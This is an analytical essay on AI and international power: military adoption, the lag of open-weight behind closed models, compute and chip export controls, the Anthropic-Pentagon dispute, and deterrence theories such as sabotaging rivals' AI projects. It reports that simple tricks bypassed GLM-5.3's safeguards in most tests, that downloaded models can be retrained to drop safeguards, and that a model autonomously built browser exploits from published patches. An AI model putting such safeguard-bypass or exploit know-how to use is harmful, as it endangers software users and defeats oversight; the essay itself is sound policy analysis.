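AI that performs well in a test may be much less useful to an army. Senior officials and experts told Pruet and colleagues that success often depends on whether armed forces can fit AI into their plans, training and decisions. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Another expert thought that leaders had enough information but lacked a "visceral" belief in what AI could do, which they would get only from using it. Shanahan said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. OpenAI, which published these interviews, sells AI to governments and benefits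 if they adopt it faster, but people with long experience of military bureaucracy gave the same diagnosis.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to affect society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. War involves both kinds. A drone operator can see within seconds whether guidance worked, so engineers can improve it week by week. A general may never learn whether a different strategy would have prevented a war, which leaves both people and AI little to learn from.

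However, AI could drive its own adoption, as Wei and Solingen suggested. It can write the software that connects it to old systems and teach staff to use it. A chatbot answers in plain language, so an analyst can start using one without a reorganisation. Recent history gives this idea some support. In July 2023 the press reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning. Less than three years later, such models were flagging targets in a war, and an official ban did not immediately end their use.

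The analyst who wrote the report about the Chinese ship had also adopted AI quickly, but the review of that report had not kept up. Armies can get AI in weeks, but they still have to learn which answers to trust, who must check them and how long a check should take. AI could do some of the checking, but a second model trained on similar data may make the same mistake as the first.

Competition makes it harder to take that time. American officials told CNN that the United States couldn't risk falling behind in case it one day had to fight China. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up military AI and remove bureaucratic barriers. Some of those barriers only waste time, but others are the checks that would have caught the false report before the aircraft took off.

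## Whether any one party controls AI

The claim that whoever controls AI will rule the world assumes that somebody can control it. Whoever commands a battleship's crew controls the ship, but several parties have some control over a frontier model. A company trains it, often on another company's chips, and a government can restrict the model's sale. If anyone publishes or steals the trained parameters, whoever has a copy can run the model without permission from any of these parties.

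The owner and the user of a data centre have different powers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The owner can cut off access to the chips, within the limits of its contract, but the user decides what to train on them. A party that wanted to rule through AI would have to direct the best systems and keep everyone else from having equally good ones.

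### The gap between models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once it is released, its developer can't take it back, so the lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one shows how long a company can keep an ability to itself.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

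The result depends on when the gap is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Earlier releases show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch's average gap, measured on a different index, was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

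The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months as of October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate but warn that some rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171.

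The British institute AISI got a similar result for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that the gap varied by task. The model was about four months behind on single security tasks and about seven on long simulated intrusions. Long tasks are closer to what an army would want, so the general figure of three months probably understates the lead that matters most in a conflict.

None of these figures directly compares China with the United States, since Ergo is American and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. But China's best public model must be at least as good as its best open-weight one, so China's public models trail America's by at most the open-weight gap on the same index.

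### The gap in compute

The difference in compute is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. Their estimate of the site's capacity was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

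The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of China's Horinger site. Even at the top of Horinger's estimated range, it would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they would still have far less capacity than Colossus 2.

According to Epoch's records, the largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Horinger was therefore about 27 months behind the record in November 2026, while Chinese open-weight models were about three months behind the best public closed models.

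One reason for the difference is that matching a leading model takes less compute than building it first. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scored 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, so the true ratio may be quite different. But Kimi K2.5's lower estimated compute is consistent with Forethought's point that laggards can copy what the leader had to discover.

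Training one good model takes only part of a country's chips. The rest determine how many copies of the model the country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. With equally good models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. This advantage matters more if AI does the research, because more copies then means more researchers.

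China has a greater shortage of chips than of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3 to one. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

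Smuggling alone would not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and by 2028 Nvidia should have about 11 times as much of it as Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, the two companies would have equal amounts of memory, but Huawei's output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This is because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

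### Models that nobody has released

Raschka counts only models the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Unreleased models can be important, since the companies used them to find the encryption weaknesses described earlier.

How much this adds to the lead depends on both sides' habits:

true lead = public lead + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

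The public lead matches the true lead only if both companies wait equally long before publishing their models. If the public lead is three months, but the leader keeps its best model private for four months and the follower publishes after one, the true lead is six months. Nobody outside the companies knows the delays, but American laboratories probably wait longer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, whereas a company that competes by giving its models away has good reason to publish quickly.

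Keeping a model private also costs a company most of the revenue it could earn by selling access. A laboratory that needs that revenue to pay for its next data centre may have to release the model sooner than it would like.

### How leads leak

A follower can learn from a stronger released model by distillation, which means sending that model a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The follower needs access to the stronger model but doesn't need to steal its parameters. Distillation is a poor way to overtake the leader, because the answers mostly reflect what the leader's model can already do.

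Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who called it the main reason they had caught up so far, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by guarding access more closely, whereas the gap would soon settle near its present size if distillation is only one of several factors.

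Stealing the leader's model, even an unreleased one, could erase a lead of any length because the thief would get the whole model at once. The theft would not provide the chips needed to run the model on a large scale. Publication can help a rival almost as much. A paper that explains a better training method helps everyone with enough compute to use it, and a company that releases a model's parameters makes the trained model itself available.

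### Export controls

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three American sources that had helped Chinese companies stay close to their American rivals: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the American government and laboratories acted against all three. Parekh imagines the American lead growing as a result to nine months, from between three and six.

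The second source had been a large gap in the controls because a Chinese company could train on chips that never entered China. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the remedy in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. From 19 November, advanced AI chips need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

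The controls last only as long as the government wants them to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling China the H200, a more advanced relative of the H100. Selling three million in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The two chips calculate at about the same speed, so three million H200s would have the computing power of about 37 sites the size of Horinger.

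Controls also encourage the other side to build its own industry. Parekh points out that Huawei, which the first Trump administration tried to cripple, has become central to China's AI effort. China's domestic industry is a poor substitute for Nvidia in the short run, as the figures above show, but in the long run it would take away the American government's ability to cut off China's supply of chips.

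On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports. Z.ai and Moonshot could therefore probably keep publishing many of their models, and no later rule could recall a model once it was published.

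Both governments are using their power to deny AI to others. The American government's power is stronger for now because it depends on chips, which are physical objects. Few companies can make the best ones, and buyers need more of them every year. Files are harder to control because a government can't stop people from copying a file that thousands of them already have.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

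A 2026 dispute in the United States tested whether a company or the government decides how the military uses an AI model. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) lists as the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

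The Pentagon said the exceptions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If the exceptions only repeated existing limits, the Pentagon would have lost very little by accepting them. The dispute was over who could change the limits later. The military can revise its own policy, and Congress can change the law, but neither could remove a limit in Anthropic's contract without Anthropic's consent.

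The government also objected on principle. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche, who wrote that military authority belongs to the president and his department, "not a tech company". The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. But a company is ordinarily free to refuse to sell its product for some purposes, and the buyer may go elsewhere.

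When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that officials more often give this label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments. The label bars the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. A wider government ban followed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that this could cost Anthropic billions in revenue.

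Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. On 27 March a judge in San Francisco blocked the ban while the case continued, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. In August the San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic and called the government's action "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

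On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority opinion, by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

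So far, neither side has got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost a customer and a good deal of other business. It also could not simply withdraw Claude from the war with Iran, where the military went on using the model after the ban. The Pentagon punished the company but did not get Claude on its own terms, because a supply-chain designation excludes a supplier without forcing it to do anything. The case shows that the American government can hurt an AI company badly, but leaves open whether it could compel one to hand over a model the government badly needed.

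### Companies against states

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the dispute to describe how a supplier can limit an army without giving it orders. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change its behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw it once the army depends on it. The army may be unable to find out why the model refused. Even an officer who approves every action has less control than it seems if the supplier has already removed some options.

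The proposed remedy is to make models replaceable. The state would own the software around the model, including the rules, the records and the final approval, so it could swap one company's model for another's. This is sensible while several companies have similar models, as they do now. It would fail if one company's model were far ahead of the rest, which is the only case in which a company might come to rule.

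Companies have enough money to influence who controls AI. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the American government invested $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Companies also understand their models better than the officials who regulate them do. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

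A company's power depends on which government it faces. The American government can damage Anthropic through contracts and courts because the company, its staff and much of its business are in the United States. A small country that rents the same model has much less leverage over the company. Segal describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the flow of AI from companies to the armed forces. This policy makes an open refusal like Anthropic's harder to imagine there.

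A government that only partly controls its companies can still be the most powerful party in AI, but it can't use all of their work as it likes. The United States, for example, has most of the world's AI compute, but in 2026 its military was in court with the maker of one of its most useful models. People who write that "the United States" leads in AI often overlook the government's limited control over these companies.

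### If everyone has it

AI could also spread so widely that many people can use it to do harm, though nobody can use it to rule. This has already begun in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos so that defenders could find and fix flaws first, and they found more than 10,000. About five months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself.

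In the Anthropic team's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, so one might discount this result slightly. Safeguards matter less when a model can be downloaded, because a person who has downloaded it can retrain it to ignore them. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

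Epoch's researchers tested what a private person could do with GLM-5.3. Software developers often publish a repair in their public code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. On computers cut off from the internet, the model used such repairs to hack six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same attempt on Chrome failed.

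As in the earlier flaw-finding model, getting better at finding flaws can't make up for patching them late. In this kind of attack, attackers learn of the flaw from the defender's patch, and a browser with over 200 million users has many who update late.

Governments have few ways to stop the spread of open models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have bound Amazon but not Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models are better than Amazon's, and it could not have recalled models people had already downloaded.

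Even as AI spreads, access to it remains unequal because compute is concentrated. A criminal with a few chips can attack a browser, but can't run the vast number of copies needed to design and test an arsenal. If the gaps of 2026 persist, the most likely result is that a few states and companies can use AI on a large scale, while very many people can use slightly older AI on a small scale. The danger depends on how much harm a small effort can do. It is greatest with the infectious germs that worry Fearon, because one successful attempt may be enough.

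Open-weight models have an advantage over closed ones for governments that fear dependence. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends no data abroad, and no foreign company or government can change the model or shut it off. The ministry's AI would be a few months behind the leader's, but the ministry would not have to obey the leader to keep it.

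## Strategies that depend on who is ahead

A government that expects someone to pull far ahead in AI can try to take the lead itself, or threaten whoever does. If it is already ahead, it can try to convince the others that they are safe. Whether each plan works depends mostly on how large the lead becomes, how long it lasts and what outsiders can see of it.

### The leading force

Drexler saw no reliable way to stop the technology everywhere, so his 1986 plan was for the right party to get it first. That party would gain a temporary but overwhelming advantage and use it to build safeguards such as active shields, while keeping its opponents from catching up. The advantage could be temporary because the shields would keep protecting people after it ended.

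The plan requires the lead to last longer than it takes to build the safeguards. If the lead is two years and the safeguards take five, the leader has to hold everyone else back for another three. That means stopping research inside other sovereign states, whose governments could easily see this as the first stage of conquest. A supporter of the plan can reply that a hostile leader would also hold others back, without building any safeguards. This is a good reason to prefer one leader to another, but it doesn't give the other states a reason to submit.

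Drexler knew how frightening such a race could be. In a later book with two co-authors, available online from the Foresight Institute, he imagined a race in molecular manufacturing with Japan leading, a resentful Europe second, and the United States catching up. Military strategists in the story study what the technology would allow and "come away shaken".

### Gubrud's criticism

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued in 1997 that a race of this kind could itself lead to war. In his paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence", he accepted that a state with a large enough lead could disarm all its rivals, but he doubted that any state would get one. Developing the technology early is very expensive, so even a huge national effort would put a country at most a few years ahead of others that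 had spent far less. In that time its leaders would have to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from arising. Gubrud thought politicians would probably lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and their rivals would be hurrying to catch up.

However, no state could be sure of this in advance. Gubrud thought the fear that a rival might get such a lead was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race, even though he considered the lead implausible.

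He also thought the race would be unusually hard to slow down. If assemblers could copy themselves every fifteen minutes, their numbers would double with each generation, and a state that started two hours late would be eight generations behind and outnumbered 256 to one. Neither side could safely wait to see what the other was doing. Once both had armed, their machines would be mixed together in the oceans and in space, close enough for a surprise attack to succeed before the victim could respond.

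Gubrud also applied the argument to AI without assemblers, since a fully automated industry can build more of itself. But he expected ordinary factories to do this much more slowly, and slower growth reduces the advantage of starting first. If automated factories doubled in number every year, a state that started two months early would be only about 12 per cent ahead. His argument about production is therefore strongest for assemblers, which nobody has built. A government can fear a sudden advantage in software just as much, so his point about fear doesn't depend on them.

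### Keeping democracies ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays update the idea of a leading force, with the United States and its allies in that role. He wanted them to have a lead both for military advantage and as a margin of safety. A leader that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can spend some months making its AI safe at the critical stage and still be first. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

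The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer is its weak point, because China would receive it just as the United States was about to become too strong for anyone to make it keep its word. He argues that China would have no better option once it knew it had lost. That holds only if China's leaders think sabotage or war would be worse than trusting an American promise, yet he wanted the deal partly to prevent a last-minute attack.

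Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI, chiefly by refusing to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He expected the most important years of AI development to come while China can't make enough good chips of its own. He also thought democracies should use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The evidence on compute supports his premise fairly well, but Chinese models have stayed much closer to American models than Chinese chips have to American chips.

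Ten months later he had become more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He also wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. These positions are compatible as long as the United States is ahead, since each month of delay shortens its lead by a month and the export controls are meant to lengthen it.

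Amodei acknowledges a similar tension within the industry. He thinks a safety-minded company has more influence on its competitors when it is ahead, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. American policy might have the same effect on China, which could see each improvement in American models as another reason to hurry.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that is behind could try to stop anyone from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, go as far as bombing data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter states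 from making such a bid.

Rivals would have two reasons to carry out the threat. If the leader controls its AI, it could threaten their survival, and if it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone. The second reason strengthens the argument, because even a government that doubts the leader could conquer it might want to stop a reckless project.

MAIM requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time and damage it badly enough, without starting a war worse than the danger.

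A bid for dominance is hard to notice because the important part happens inside computers. Satellites can find a large data centre, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out that few companies make the advanced chips that a large project needs. He also notes, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a country can run a data centre in another country's territory, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might make major discoveries in a small data centre, where outsiders would see almost nothing. A rival can therefore guess fairly well who could attempt a bid, but will find it much harder to tell whether one has begun.

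Timing makes this worse. A rival that attacks early may destroy an ordinary commercial project, but if it waits, its opponent may already have used AI to improve its defences. Suppose the dangerous stage lasts six months from the first clear sign, and a rival needs four months to confirm what it has seen and prepare an attack, leaving two months to spare. If faster AI research shortens the stage to three months, the rival must act before it has finished confirming, so faster progress would push governments towards attacking on suspicion.

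The attacks least likely to start a war are also likely to achieve the least. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, notes that an attack small enough to deny will usually have limited effects, and that crippling the American AI industry from the air would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties. The victim might respond with nuclear weapons once an attack passed some threshold between these two, and neither side knows where that threshold is. The threat of retaliation in kind would not always prevent an attack either. Mueller and two colleagues suggest that if both sides lost data centres, the side losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen".

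Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem, because even a few warheads do unbearable damage. Sabotage usually only delays a project, and a company with copies of its model in several places can start again.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the AI powers are already in a state of MAIM because sabotage is relatively easy. They argue that states should therefore make it safer by telling each other in advance which actions would bring which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. The first two measures would help limit escalation. Greater openness would make detection easier, but rivals would have to agree to it, and it would not slow the research down.

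### When a state that is behind would attack

Whether such a state has a good reason to attack depends partly on how AI's benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues describe a simple scenario with two nations. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The other will always be behind, and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI's benefits come gradually, the second nation loses by attacking and can accept the result of waiting. If they come abruptly and quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could leave the second nation worse off than a war would. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, because AI is useful to it even if it has no enemies.

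The numbers in this example are invented. If the state that is behind attacks, it suffers 30 units of harm from retaliation and lost trade, and has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the leader's project. If the attack fails, the danger is as great as before. The state thinks that, unless stopped, the leader is 90 per cent likely to gain an advantage and use it. That would do the state 20 units of harm if AI's benefits come gradually and 100 if they come abruptly.

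| Expected loss for the state that is behind | Benefits come gradually | Benefits come abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| It attacks | 30 + 0.5 × 18 = 39 | 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 75 |

In general, attacking is the better choice only if

cost of attacking < chance of success × believed likelihood of the harm × size of the harm.

In the gradual case, an attack is not worthwhile whatever the state believes about the leader, because even if it were certain that the harm would come, the right-hand side would be only 0.5 × 20 = 10. In the abrupt case, the state should attack once it thinks the harm is more than 60 per cent likely.

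Pruet and colleagues also consider AI that is extraordinary in a few areas, such as computer security, and ordinary elsewhere. If a sudden advantage of that kind made the other state lose 50 units, it would lose 45 by waiting and 52.5 by attacking, so it would still wait. An advantage in a single field becomes a reason for war only if the field is vital, for example if the advantage would let the leader suddenly find the other side's nuclear forces.

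### Attacks based on a false belief

The likelihood in this calculation is the government's own estimate. This is the central point of Mueller's chapter. He thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than how fast it is coming. A state might launch a preventive attack to avoid falling hopelessly behind, even if the advantage it feared was technically impossible. Fearon's argument that AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence would therefore deter such an attack only if governments believed it.

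Mueller sorts ways of preventing an attack into three groups, each of which changes a different number in the illustration. The leading state can protect its AI industry with stronger security and spare capacity. If this cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50 to 30 per cent, the state that is behind gains nothing by attacking, even if it is certain the harm will come. The leading state can also threaten to retaliate, which has the same effect if it raises the penalty for attacking from 30 to 50. Finally, it can reassure its rival. If the rival comes to think the harm is only 50 per cent likely, its expected loss is 50 if it waits and 55 if it attacks.

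Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, which needs them to be easy to damage. If both powers follow Mueller's advice, neither can use the threat of sabotage to stop the other's bid for dominance. If they follow Hendrycks and colleagues, they accept that an attack will stay tempting. MAIM makes more sense than Mueller's advice for someone who fears a successful bid for dominance more than a mistaken attack.

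Mueller thinks China might not want to attack. It might be content to let the Americans make the discoveries, then steal or copy them and put them to better use. Destroying American laboratories would then harm its own plans. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller expects deterrence to keep preventing most large wars, because leaders tend to avoid risks they can see. But one of his examples, Japan's decision in 1941, shows that a government may choose war when it thinks the alternative is slow defeat.

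He recommends that whichever country is ahead avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims when they want investment.

Some of the most alarming forecasts come from people who want AI to slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The forecasters, who belong to the AI Futures Project, all expect that AI will probably replace human AI researchers entirely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Governments can read these forecasts too. If the forecast is right, hiding it would leave everyone unprepared, so the leader has to reassure others through what it does with its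 AI, not by playing down how good it is.

### Whether a faster race is safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks reaching AGI quickly could help keep the peace. She argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and tend to assume the worst. The sooner that period ends, the fewer chances they have to misjudge each other. AGI could then help governments simulate a crisis and see how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

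Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Companies already cut corners to keep up with competitors. Outside testers used to have months with some new models and now often have days or weeks, and the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Armies under the same pressure might let automated systems respond to each other so quickly that a war starts before anyone understands what is happening. Brundage calls this a "flash war", after the 2010 "flash crash" in the stock market, in which automated trading played a large part. He also fears that a state might attack because it thinks it has only weeks left to act.

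The early Cold War can support either view. Kreps attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba to uncertainty between the superpowers. Gubrud blamed much of the danger in those years on the pace of weapons development, and above all on long-range missiles, which cut warning times to minutes. Both explanations are plausible, since weapons that change quickly are also hard to track.

The disagreement is partly about openness. Kreps assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress, for example from published test results and the size of data centres. She admits that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival hides. This is a serious problem for her argument, because she relies on openness to make speed safe, and a close race gives both sides more reason to hide.

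Kreps and Brundage also had different timetables in mind. In 2025, Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and shortening such a long period of uncertainty would be valuable. Brundage, writing the same year, expected computers to do nearly all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. Speeding up can't shorten the uncertain period by much now that so little of it is left, but it can still take away the time needed for testing.

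### Convincing rivals that a lead is safe

The leader could also try to lower its rivals' fear directly. In what Patell and Guest call restraint, the United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it became able to. They argue that this would benefit the United States itself, since a preventive war would be terrible for Americans even if they won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of trying to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

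Restraint works only if rivals can believe in it, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is hard to achieve. A promise is usually credible because breaking it would bring a penalty, but a state about to dominate the world would gain so much by breaking its word that an ordinary penalty would not stop it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. For example, if AI made the United States vastly richer, losing a sum that is enormous today might no longer matter to it. An aggressive government could also act peacefully until it had the advantage.

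A public promise would also be less credible than usual. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominated state might never get the chance.

They reply that rivals need not be fully convinced. A government would fear for its survival only if it believed three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it for conquest. In the illustration above, if a rival thinks each is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the combined likelihood is 73 per cent and the rival should attack. At 80 per cent each, the combined likelihood is 51 per cent and the rival should wait. A modest increase in doubt about all three could therefore be enough to prevent an attack,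 although real governments don't know their own thresholds this precisely.

The United States could go further than promises by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, or by changing the rules on who may start a war. Foreclosure guarantees, Patell and Guest's term for steps that would make conquest very difficult or impossible, would be better still. Specifications are weaker than such guarantees because whoever controls the model can rewrite them. A foreign government that watched Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would also have learned that the American military wanted fewer such limits on models.

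A company's promises might not reassure anyone about the state either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as part of American state power.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, a leading AI company, slowed down on its own by postponing pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision.

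Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, giving up six weeks would halve its lead.

The effect on the world is probably much smaller. One company's pause doesn't stop its competitors, and its own researchers can carry on with the models they already have.

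Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waits to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for the industry, delayed it by about four months. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because a company has to wait again with every new model, but they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace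 the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85, which makes the slowdown in his comparison much smaller.

The delay has some value as a signal to rivals because it was expensive. But it showed caution about accidents, and China may worry mainly about what the American government would do with an AI that worked perfectly. Better security also makes the model harder to steal, which protects the lead. Outsiders can't easily check that a company has slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Even some Americans doubt Anthropic's sincerity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thinks Amodei wants to keep going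 at full speed.

The delay also points to a weakness in MAIM. If a company's researchers can keep working with existing models while training stops, a rival might gain very little time from a cyberattack that ruined one training run. To gain months, the rival would have to destroy the computers the researchers are still using, which is much more likely to start a war.

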